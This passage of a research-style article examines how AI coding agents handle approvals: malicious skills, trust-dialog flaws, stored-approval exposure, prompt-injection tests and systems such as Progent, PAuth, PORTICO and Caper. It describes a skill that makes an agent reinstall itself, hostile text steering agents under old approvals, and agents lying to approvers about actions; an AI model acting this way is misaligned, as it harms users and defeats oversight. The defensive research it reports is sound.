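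Vercel and Microsoft took down the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. This stopped new installations from those pages but did not remove copies that people had already made. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may remain in other repositories, in other catalogues and on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says that users still have to remove the skills by hand. Neither source describes a way for the marketplace to disable an installed copy or even notify its user.

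Zenity Labs advises companies to find out which agents and developer machines used the skills, search their network records for contact with the attacker's server, and replace every password and key that the program could have reached unless they can rule out that it ran. A security department can do this, but a freelancer who tried a trending skill in July may not have heard about the problem.

Even the takedowns were often incomplete. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February while a variant with a slightly different name remained available and had nearly 100 installations. Antiy CERT found that ClawHub's clean-up had missed some malicious skills. OpenClaw has since added a way for users to report skills, which may speed up removal from the catalogue but does not affect copies already on a laptop. Hoppe could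 still open AIR's test skill in the GitHub collection in September, three months after AIR publicly explained how it worked.

Deleting the folder may not be enough either. One malicious skill that Zenity examined directs the agent to add a line to its own standing instructions, so that the agent reinstalls the skill if someone removes it.

Version-bound approval would provide part of a recall system. A runtime that stores a hash for every approved plug-in has a precise list of what it has installed, regardless of folder names. A marketplace could publish the hashes of known malicious versions, and the runtime could refuse to load any plug-in that matched. The list would need constant additions, because an attacker could avoid a match by changing one character in the plug-in, and a recall could not undo the theft of a password. A recall system would also let whoever maintains the list disable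 software on other people's computers, including by mistake.

Some companies can already buy a form of recall for plug-ins. Sequoia Capital describes an AIR product that can revoke a bad skill across thousands of agents at once.

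## Approvals that outlast the task or project they were given for

The flaw in Cursor let someone change a server's command after a user had approved it. Even when nobody alters the plug-in, an approval can allow more than the user intended because it applies beyond the occasion that prompted it. In coding agents, approving a project folder can activate plug-ins that the project's author chose. Saving an approval for one command can let later commands run without a prompt in other tasks, and even in other projects.

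### One answer for a whole folder

A programmer who downloads a project and opens it in a command-line agent usually has to say first whether they trust the folder. Besides code, the folder may hold settings for the agent, including which MCP servers to start and which hooks to run. Teams share these settings so that every member has the same tools. When the project comes from a stranger, trusting the folder turns on any tools the stranger chose.

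*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in how Claude Code handled such settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu work at Check Point, which also found the Cursor flaw.

They tested hooks first. They had read in Claude Code's dialog that it might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another prompt before any hook ran, as there is for ordinary shell commands. When they answered yes, a hook in their test project immediately opened the calculator. Anthropic completed a fix on 26 August 2025 by making the warning in the dialog clearer.

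The new dialog included a notice that a project's MCP servers could run commands. But a project's settings file could approve the project's own servers, and Claude Code then started them before the user had answered. This time the calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog. Since 22 September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's answer before starting the servers. The flaw is CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

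The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic's servers. A project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server, and Claude Code sent several requests containing the key there while the trust dialog was still open. An attacker with the key could also reach files that the customer's colleagues kept in the same workspace. Anthropic's fix of 28 December 2025 blocks all requests until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

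TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* gives severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10 to the two flaws with CVE numbers, and lists a third without one. Check Point's timeline shows that the third is the hooks flaw. It was the only one of the three in which the code ran after the user had said yes, but Anthropic still fixed it by giving the user more information.

### The same question in four agents

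By May 2026, much of that extra information had gone again, according to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's servers could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with those servers switched off. This was apparently the warning Anthropic had added after Check Point's first report. The newer dialog asks only whether this is "a project you created or one you trust". It does not mention servers and no longer offers the option to leave them off.

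Adversa AI, a security company, built a test project whose settings approved its own server. One press of Enter on the dialog started the server before the model had done anything. Like any local MCP server, it had the user's own privileges, so it could read access keys and the source code of other projects, although the dialog spoke only of files "here". The same thing happened in three other agents:

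| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists them | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

An Adversa adviser told SecurityWeek that the behaviour was "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs" and not a Claude Code issue.

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative of the four because it lists the servers, which a user who expects none will notice. But the project's author chooses the servers' names. Adversa AI's example of a malicious server is called "linter", a name that a real linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) could also have.

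On a build server, which runs tests on proposed changes to a project, Claude Code runs without a screen, so nobody sees or answers the dialog. Anthropic's official GitHub integration automatically enables the project's servers. Someone could therefore propose a change to a public project that starts a program to read the build server's passwords and keys. Adversa AI confirmed this by planting a secret in its own repository, and it advises against running Claude Code on proposed changes from untrusted people.

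### Whether a yes to the folder is a yes to its plug-ins

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. Adversa AI says Anthropic considers the dialog the security boundary for everything in the project's configuration, so code that runs before the user answers breaks that boundary, but code that runs after the user says yes has their consent. Anthropic did not respond when Help Net Security requested comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, so this account of its reasoning comes from Adversa AI, which criticised it.

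The position is clear, and anyone who opens a stranger's project in a development tool takes some risk. Adversa AI complains that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to, but it doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line. Anthropic's handling of the hooks flaw supports the complaint, because in that case too the code ran after the user approved, and Anthropic still judged that the user had known too little.

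Claude Code also treats comparable settings differently. It shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" preselected, when a project tries to switch off the agent's permission prompts. It shows no second warning when a project approves its own servers, even though those servers start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. That may explain why only one setting has the red warning, but not why the first dialog leaves out the servers.

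Adversa AI asks for better wording and also wants Claude Code to ignore any server approval that comes from inside the project, so that only the user or an administrator can approve a server. Anthropic has already restricted what project files can do in other ways. According to Adversa AI, they can no longer redirect Claude Code's traffic. Donenfeld and Vanunu mention only the delay until the user answers, which by itself would not have protected the key of anyone who then said yes.

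Companies can already impose a similar restriction through centrally managed settings, which a project cannot override. Adversa AI's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that he had rarely seen companies do so.

Trust in a folder can also last for months while its contents change. Antunovic, in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, writes that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all keep a folder's approval for later sessions, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closed a report about this in February 2026 without a fix. The post promotes a scanning tool and does not name the researchers who made the report, so it is weak evidence for what OpenAI and Google decided. Still, Antunovic sensibly proposes tying approval to a specific version of the project's settings files and showing the user a summary of what changed.

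### What an agent stores after a yes

Users approve single commands far more often than folders, and each lasting approval can leave a rule behind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined the source code of eight coding agents to find out what those rules contain. They then created approvals in the programs themselves and varied one detail of the action at a time to check that each program matched later actions to earlier approvals as its code suggested.

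Goose stores only the name of the tool, so a user who permanently approves one shell command has approved every shell command. Gemini CLI stores the first word of a command, so when a user approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which sets who may open one file, the saved rule covers `chmod` for any file.

Codex stores the opening words of a command. These can be as specific as `python3 runner.py` or as broad as `python3`, which covers every Python program. OpenCode stores the exact command.

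All four keep these rules for later sessions. OpenCode applies them only in the project where the user gave the approval. Codex stores its rules outside the project, so an approval given in one project also applies in others.

The other four agents do not build up a lasting list of permitted actions this way. OpenHands drops its approvals when the conversation ends, Cline and Continue rely on configuration settings, and Aider stores only refusals. Claude Code, which is not among the eight, has an "npm test *" rule that resembles a Codex prefix limited to a single repository.

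To compare how quickly the rules add up, Zhang and colleagues define an exposure measure:

*E*(*h*) = P(the action runs silently after *h* earlier tasks | the action would need a prompt in a fresh state)

Suppose 50 of an agent's next actions would cause a prompt on a new installation. If 6 of them run without one after 64 tasks, exposure is 6/50, or 0.12. Actions that never need approval, such as file reads in many agents, don't count.

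The earlier tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for testing agents. The researchers measured exposure on actions that had not been used to create the approvals.

| Agent | What the rule stores | Exposure after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Tool name | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | First word of the command | 0.84 |
| Codex | Opening words of the command | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | Exact command | 0.11 |

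Goose reached 1.00 after one task, so from then on it didn't ask about any of the test actions. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two. Codex took 64 tasks to reach the level Gemini CLI reached after one.

Codex and OpenCode have surprisingly similar exposure, given that a prefix covers more commands than an exact match does. Zhang and colleagues point out that exposure also depends on how much the old and new tasks overlap. Terminal-Bench tasks vary a lot, so a programmer who runs the same few commands in one project every day would probably see higher exposure with both agents.

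Users save approvals so that later actions run without a prompt, and they want most of those actions, so high exposure isn't harmful in itself. Exposure measures how many chances to refuse users have lost, which matters once somebody else can influence what the agent does.

### How stored approvals help an attacker

The attack depends on ordinary work leaving behind a stored approval that an attacker could exploit. In a later task, the attacker uses hostile text or altered files to make the agent act under that approval.

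Zhang and colleagues first tested this in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the data contains hostile instructions. They ran 508 cases with six language models and added a layer that stored approvals the way the real agents do. They chose the earlier, harmless tasks without checking whether the resulting approvals would help the attack.

An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action, the runtime lets the action through without a prompt, and the action has the intended effect. The success rate is therefore a product of three probabilities. For GPT-4.1, with approvals stored by tool name, it works out as follows:

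After 1 task: 0.393 × 0.173 × 0.780 ≈ 0.053

After 64 tasks: 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279

Nearly all the increase in successful attacks came from the runtime letting through a larger share of attempts. The model attempted the harmful action about equally often in both conditions, and its attempts did not become more effective. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempts fell from 90% of cases to 48% as the history grew, but successful attacks rose from none to 35%.

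The starting rate of zero is partly a result of the set-up, because the test layer withheld every action that reached a prompt, as though the user always refused. A user who approves everything without reading would have been exposed from the beginning, and stored approvals would have raised the rate by less. The increase of up to 35.1 percentage points therefore measures the protection an attentive user loses when the prompts stop.

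The researchers then kept the 64-task history and narrowed what each approval covered. With scope-level matching, approval to email one person covers everyone at the same web domain. With exact-resource matching, it covers only that person. They also tried two designs that derive permission from the current task, Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025) and PAuth (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *Beyond OAuth*, 2026).

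| What permits an action | Attack success, four affected models | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier approval of the same tool | 11.4–35.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Earlier approval in the same scope | 1.6–11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier approval of the exact resource | 1.2–3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Current task, under Progent | 0–0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Current task, under PAuth's rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

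Llama and Claude stayed near zero throughout because they rarely attempted the harmful action. Llama attempted it in about 3% of cases and Claude in one of 508, and a stored approval has no effect on an action the model never attempts. However, all the attacks used one fixed template, so the result does not show how either model would respond to a more carefully written attack.

The bottom two rows may not show how well the full systems work, because Zhang and colleagues tested partial versions of both. They implemented only PAuth's rule that permission comes from the current task, and every harmful action in the test lay outside that task, so the rule was bound to block them all. They ran Progent with the policy it writes at the start of a task, without its later updates.

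They also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose directly, on 55 Terminal-Bench cases. They kept the approved action the same but changed something it relied on, such as a script, a code library or a settings file. Stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents. Goose, which had the broadest rules, was affected by four of the five kinds of change, Gemini CLI by three, and Codex only slightly.

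The researchers selected those cases from 133 candidates, keeping only the ones in which the changed file or setting demonstrably altered what the approved action did. The average therefore indicates how much a stored approval matters when such a change is possible, but it is weak evidence of how many real projects are vulnerable to it.

### Why an exact match can still be wrong

In one live case, the task included running a script that measures the speed of a program for choosing investments. The test harness, standing in for the user, gave Goose permanent approval to use the shell. The researchers then added a harmless extra action to the script. With the stored approval, Goose ran the changed script without requesting approval again in all five repetitions. Without the stored approval, Goose requested approval before running the changed script, and the harness denied the request.

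Goose's rule was very broad, but a rule for that exact command would have given the same result, because the command had not changed. When a user approves a command, a runtime with exact matching stores the approval and runs any later command with the same text without asking again. Like a server entry in Cursor, the stored approval contains only the command's text. The script's contents, the libraries it loads and the settings it reads can therefore all change without triggering a new approval request.

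Exact matching also fails when the files stay the same but the purpose changes. In the AgentDojo tests, the key for a payment contains the operation and the recipient's account. If a user approves a payment to their landlord in March, a payment to the same account in April will also match, even if a hostile message prompted it. Between 1.2 and 3.9% of attacks still succeeded this way against the four affected models.

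In Codex, a match can also affect where a command runs. Zhang and colleagues found that Codex's sandbox blocked a test program from writing outside the project folder, but that the mode Codex selected after a rule matched allowed the same write. The old approval removed both the prompt and the sandbox's protection. The researchers tested these steps separately, not as one attack, and told the vendor before publishing.

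Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the circumstances that gave the approval its meaning, checking them again before each use, and showing the user what has changed. For a script, this could be a content hash, as in a version-bound approval. But a command may depend on dozens of files, and the researchers leave open how to find the smallest set that matters.

Coding agents add a practical difficulty because test commands often read files the agent has just edited. If the hash covered those files, the agent's own edits would cancel the approval before almost every test run. If it left them out, an attacker could hide a change in them.

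### Permission that comes from the task

Progent and PAuth base permissions on the user's current request instead of a stored rule, so an approval from last month doesn't apply to today's task.

In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a policy that lists the permitted tools and the values each may receive. An ordinary program with no language model then checks every tool call against the policy. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. These tasks require more tools, so Progent proposes a wider policy.

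Another program, a logic solver, compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy permits only calls that the old one already permitted, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. For instance, once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the messaging permission to that one recipient without an approval prompt. If a hostile email then leads the model to propose forwarding the whole inbox, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the call stays blocked unless someone approves it.

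On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. In those runs, it accepted every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

But users see the same kind of request whether an expansion is legitimate or malicious, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken approval weakens the protection. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it can block a script from starting but can't control what the script does once it is running, which was the problem with Cherny's GIF skill.

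PAuth is stricter and covers online services. Many of these use OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their account at another. OAuth permission usually covers a type of action, such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or recipient. Sharma and colleagues want the task to authorise only the exact operations it requires, so that no permission remains when the task ends.

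Their example is a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's server reads the task independently and works out which call to expect:

transfer(from the user, to Citi, Citi balance ÷ 4)

Citi's server signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot make up a different one. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi without asking the user. Chase asks the user before accepting a payment of $101 to Citi, or of $100 to anyone else.

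In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 harmless tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls. Of the harmless tasks, 26 needed at least five calls each, which the user would otherwise have had to check one at a time.

This precision requires the user to state the task unambiguously and review it carefully, and every server to have a language model that translates it correctly. "Pay a quarter of my balance" is unambiguous, but "fix the failing tests" does not specify which files the agent will edit or which commands it will run. PAuth also relies on servers to check incoming calls, so it would not restrict a skill's script that reads files on the user's own laptop.

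### Permission that ends before the task does

An agent may need access to a file in one stage of a long coding task but not in the next. Research has paid little attention to ending such permissions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and counts permissions and credentials as part of that information. It finds much more work on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing it or giving it up.

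*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that ends permissions in the middle of a task. Someone first writes a task contract stating what the agent may use at the start, what else it may request, and which event ends each extra permission.

In one example, the agent is changing how a program handles time limits. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it requests a second source file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract, and the agent receives a temporary handle for that file. The handle stops working once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the model cannot prolong or shorten the permission by writing that a stage is or isn't finished. A request for an unrelated file of packaging notes fails from the start.

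Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to use a file again after the relevant stage had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other system allowed all ten. Since the other system could not refuse, the result mainly confirms that PORTICO works as designed.

On a set of coding tasks that required extra access partway through, agents under PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Some of those 180 runs went beyond what the task allowed, which never happened under PORTICO. When agents could not request anything beyond their starting permissions, only 21% of runs succeeded, so most of PORTICO's usefulness comes from letting agents request more access.

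In another test, on real software projects, PORTICO finished 31 of 42 runs, while a version that never withdrew permissions finished all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it, and sometimes the model did not request the permission again.

Withdrawal also shortens the period in which an altered file can do harm, but does not remove the risk. A PORTICO handle identifies a file and what the agent may do with it, but not the file's contents, so the handle still works if someone changes the file while the handle is valid.

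### What repeated work costs

Agents store approvals because users often repeat the same actions. A programmer who runs the same test command in twenty tasks a week can approve it once in OpenCode and not be asked again in that project. If the agent kept no approvals between tasks and had no other source of permission, the programmer would have to approve the command at least twenty times a week. Zhang and colleagues accept these repeated requests in exchange for the zero in their table, since any design that prevents reuse across tasks also prevents the reuse that users wanted.

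Progent and PAuth derive permission from the user's request, so a repeated action needs no prompt if the new task clearly calls for it. However, PAuth users must describe tasks more exactly, and Progent users must judge an occasional expansion of permissions. With PORTICO, whoever writes the contracts does the extra work, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

Permissions that expire cause the most trouble for agents that run on a schedule. When an agent updates a report every night, no user is there to approve its requests, so if its permission expires after each run, the report could stay unfinished until morning. The agent's owner has a strong reason to choose a lasting approval, but would not be there to notice if the agent misused it.

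## What an approval prompt leaves out

A person answering an approval prompt can judge only from the information they have. A coding agent's prompt usually shows the exact command, but for many commands that text doesn't determine what will run.

### One command and two build scripts

`npm run build` is a common command in web development. npm is a tool for installing JavaScript code libraries and running a project's routine jobs. According to *scripts*, a page of npm's official documentation, the command runs whatever the project's package.json file lists under "build". If the file also has "prebuild" and "postbuild" entries, npm runs those before and after. Any of these entries can run another file, which can run more. Someone who approves `npm run build` is therefore approving a command whose instructions are in files that the prompt doesn't display.

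Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, built two projects with the same package.json. In both, the command ran a script called build.js. In one project the script wrote a file. In the other it wrote the same file and then sent a network request to an address on the same computer, so no data left the machine. The researchers' policy allowed the build to start programs and change files but not to use the network, so it permitted the first build and forbade the second, although the command was identical. Opening package.json would not have revealed the difference, because only build.js differed.

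The researchers use "approval laundering" for cases where an approval record names the command correctly but omits an effect of the work that the command starts. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) uses the phrase for mismatches between what a person approved and what the runtime carries out. The build example had no such mismatch, since the approved command was exactly the one that ran.

These unseen steps don't require an attacker either. Programmers who type `npm run build` themselves start the same steps, and usually want them to run. But an attacker who can edit build.js can run code the same way, and the prompt will look the same.

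### Why no rule can get both builds right

Let *I* stand for everything the decision-maker can use, including the command, any other text on the screen and anything they already know about the project. Let *q* be the correct decision and *F* the rule that turns *I* into a decision, possibly with some randomness. For the two builds:

*I*₁ = *I*₂, but *q*₁ ≠ *q*₂

Since the inputs are the same, *F*(*I*₁) = *F*(*I*₂). Suppose the rule allows the command with probability *p*. It is right about the local build with probability *p* and about the network build with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule cannot always be right about both builds. A rule that always allows the command gets every local build right and every network build wrong, while a coin toss gets each right half the time.

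More attention cannot help when the two cases look the same. The two-line proof doesn't depend on how the decision-maker arrives at *p*, so it holds for a careful expert as much as for a careless beginner.

The limit does not apply if *I* includes something that differs between the cases. If the prompt displays build.js, or if the programmer wrote the script an hour ago and remembers it, then *I*₁ ≠ *I*₂ and a rule can in principle decide both cases correctly. Formally, even a content hash would be enough, although a person could not tell from it which script uses the network.

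Seeing the difference makes a correct decision possible but doesn't guarantee one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues wrote a program that inspected the project's files before the build, and it correctly allowed the local build and blocked the network one. When they rewrote the network script in five other ways, the program blocked three versions and allowed two.

If nothing can reveal the difference in advance, the runtime can assume that the command will have every effect it might have, ask again at a later step, refuse the command, or run it in a sandbox where the unknown effects do little harm. Each option has a drawback. For instance, refusing every build whose script might use the network also blocks builds that wouldn't have used it.

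### How much the approvals omitted

The researchers compared 111 approvals with records of what then ran to find out how often approvals omit something. They sorted effects into six classes: starting programs, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, creating containers and using MCP. They counted an approval as incomplete if the run had an effect from a class the approval didn't cover.

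They counted the incomplete approvals three times, using more information each time. The first count used only the fields in the approval. The second also used what that kind of command usually does, and the third also used what a program could infer from the project's files before the run.

| Origin of the approvals | Approvals | Incomplete, approval fields only | With the command's usual meaning | With project files |
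|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built test cases | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared test cases run in several agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

One of the public projects was Vite, a popular web development tool. Claude Code's prompt showed the exact command for installing Vite's dependencies. The researchers recorded this command as starting a program, but the installation also ran a follow-up script and wrote files. Anyone who knows what installing a package involves would expect new files, so this approval is incomplete in the first count but not in the second.

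In the second count, two approvals from public projects were still incomplete. Both were for calls to a documentation tool on an MCP server. The approval named the tool but left out that using it meant contacting a remote server. That information was in a 123-byte configuration file in the project.

The researchers constructed 100 of the 111 cases, so the total of 40 in 111 does not estimate how often approvals fall short in daily work. The figure of 10 in 11 for public projects comes from real software, but most of those omissions were file changes like Vite's. The six classes are also coarse. "Changes files" covers both saving a finished build and overwriting a private key, so users might not learn what they need to know even from a complete approval.

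The researchers had evidence that someone or something had allowed the exact command in only eight of the 40 gaps. None met their full standard of proof, which also required tying the approval to the project's exact contents and to the recorded run. The 40 gaps therefore do not amount to 40 bad authorisations.

### Predicting effects before the run

The third count was retrospective, so the researchers tested whether a runtime could supply the missing effects before the approval decision. Their program reads package.json, build scripts, container instructions, MCP settings and similar files, and attaches a list of expected effects to the approval. They finalized the program and its predictions before running 18 workflows, each from a different project that was new to the program. One workflow failed during setup.

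In the other 17 workflows, approvals based on the command alone omitted 10 effects. Approvals that also used the program's predictions omitted three, all file changes. The program predicted the exact set of effects in 13 workflows, compared with nine for the command alone.

The improvement came with many more approval prompts. The accompanying policy required further approval whenever the program found extra effects, warnings or a mechanism that could start further steps, which happened in 17 of the 18 cases. In nine of them, the run had no effects beyond those the command already implied. Frequent prompts wear down attention, so prompting almost every time could undo much of the benefit of the better information.

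Zhang, Xia and colleagues later replayed the same data under a stricter rule that triggered a prompt only for additional effects and warnings. It would have triggered one in seven of the 18 cases. However, it would have triggered none in two of the seven workflows where the command alone had left something out.

### Running the command before deciding

A runtime can also observe a command's effects instead of predicting them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, runs the command in the sandbox with the network switched off, and records what happens. It reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of protected files such as stored passwords. A language model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result;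 otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless version of the tool. Like the two build.js projects, each pair looked identical to anyone who saw only the request and the command.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
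|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The model in the top row allowed much less harm, but largely by refusing commands, including most of the harmless ones. Harm fell further with predicted effects, but unnecessary refusals did not, and the researchers attribute their persistence to the model's remaining uncertainty. With observed effects, there was slightly more harm than with predicted ones, but almost no unnecessary refusals.

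In one task, the user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, which would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script, which left the tables intact.

Caper handles only shell commands, and it keeps the network off during the trial run because it can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. The hidden download in Cherny's GIF skill would presumably have appeared in the report as a failed connection. But a program could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay the harm until a later command. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in these ways.

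### What people look for, and what helps them

Caper's approver was a language model, but a person could read the same kind of report. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Asked what they look at, 31.8% said they check the file named in the request and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

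About three quarters of the practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These limits concern what a command does, but `npm run build` doesn't name any files or show whether the script reads or deletes anything, so a practitioner can approve a command that crosses their own limits. One interviewee described approving an action and then having the agent do something they didn't expect.

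*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller prompt changes what people approve. The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, among four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

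In one scenario, a user wants an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

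The simplest display gave a short description of the action. The next added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. A fuller one also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps in time order. The last had the same facts as the log display, but linked the relevant steps in a statement above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It did not show the volunteer whether this broke the user's instruction.

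| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Stating the consequence was associated with a further reduction of 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. With 20 people per display, this further reduction is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

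Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest displays. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe a file that has passed through several intermediate versions.

Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. For someone who answers fifty prompts a day, that adds about 14 minutes a day. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, nearly every request is harmless, and people might stop reading the consequence statement the way they stop reading other prompts.

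The volunteers saw only correct statements. In practice, a monitoring program would have to produce them. In a separate test with two AI agents and no human participants, that program detected 107 of 120 violations. It found 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 of those 80 when its records of the agent's activity were incomplete. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer gets a prompt that looks complete but doesn't mention the violation.

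Naming a general type of consequence may help users less than describing the specific consequence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four plain categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in a group asked to approve or block each action.

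Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules seldom settled anything in advance. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. A category such as "send or publish" doesn't tell people whether they requested this particular message. The fuller displays in the invoice experiment repeated the user's own instruction, which may have helped more than the log did. Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log at the same time, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

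### Approvals bound to the exact action

A prompt can also mislead because the agent wrote it, or because the action changes after the user approves it. European payment rules address a similar problem by tying the code that a payer enters to the amount and recipient on the screen. If either changes, the code no longer works. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents.

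In their system the agent sends each proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. For an action that needs approval, the gateway does the following:

1. It writes the action in a standard form that includes every argument, and computes a hash of it.
2. It builds the approval card from that form, not from the agent's description.
3. It sends the card to the user's phone, which signs the hash if the user approves.
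4. It carries out the stored action once. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different arguments, the gateway refuses.

This resembles version-bound approval, except that the hash covers one action instead of a plug-in's files. Many tools for building agents don't link approval to the action in this way. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could measure, four allowed someone to change the action between approval and execution. The researchers did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

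The approvers in the tests were simulated users with assumed error rates or language models, not people. Scripted attacks that changed the action after approval always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to the action, and never succeeded against the full system. That result follows from the design and doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is.

The content of the card matters only if the approver uses it. In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description of the request mentions only the boss, while the gateway's card lists both recipients. All 15 language models in the test approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

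Across 23 test attacks of eight kinds, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's description and 98% of the time when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, and none when shown the description. Most of these refusals of harmless requests happened because the test materials contained placeholder text where a real report would have been. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

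The card also included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The explanation did not mislead the language models, but one simulated user believed the agent's words whenever they were visible. Against that user, attacks in which the agent lied about its action succeeded 54% of the time, at least as often as when the user saw only the agent's description. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%. How real people would respond to the box is unknown.

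### What an exact approval still does not cover

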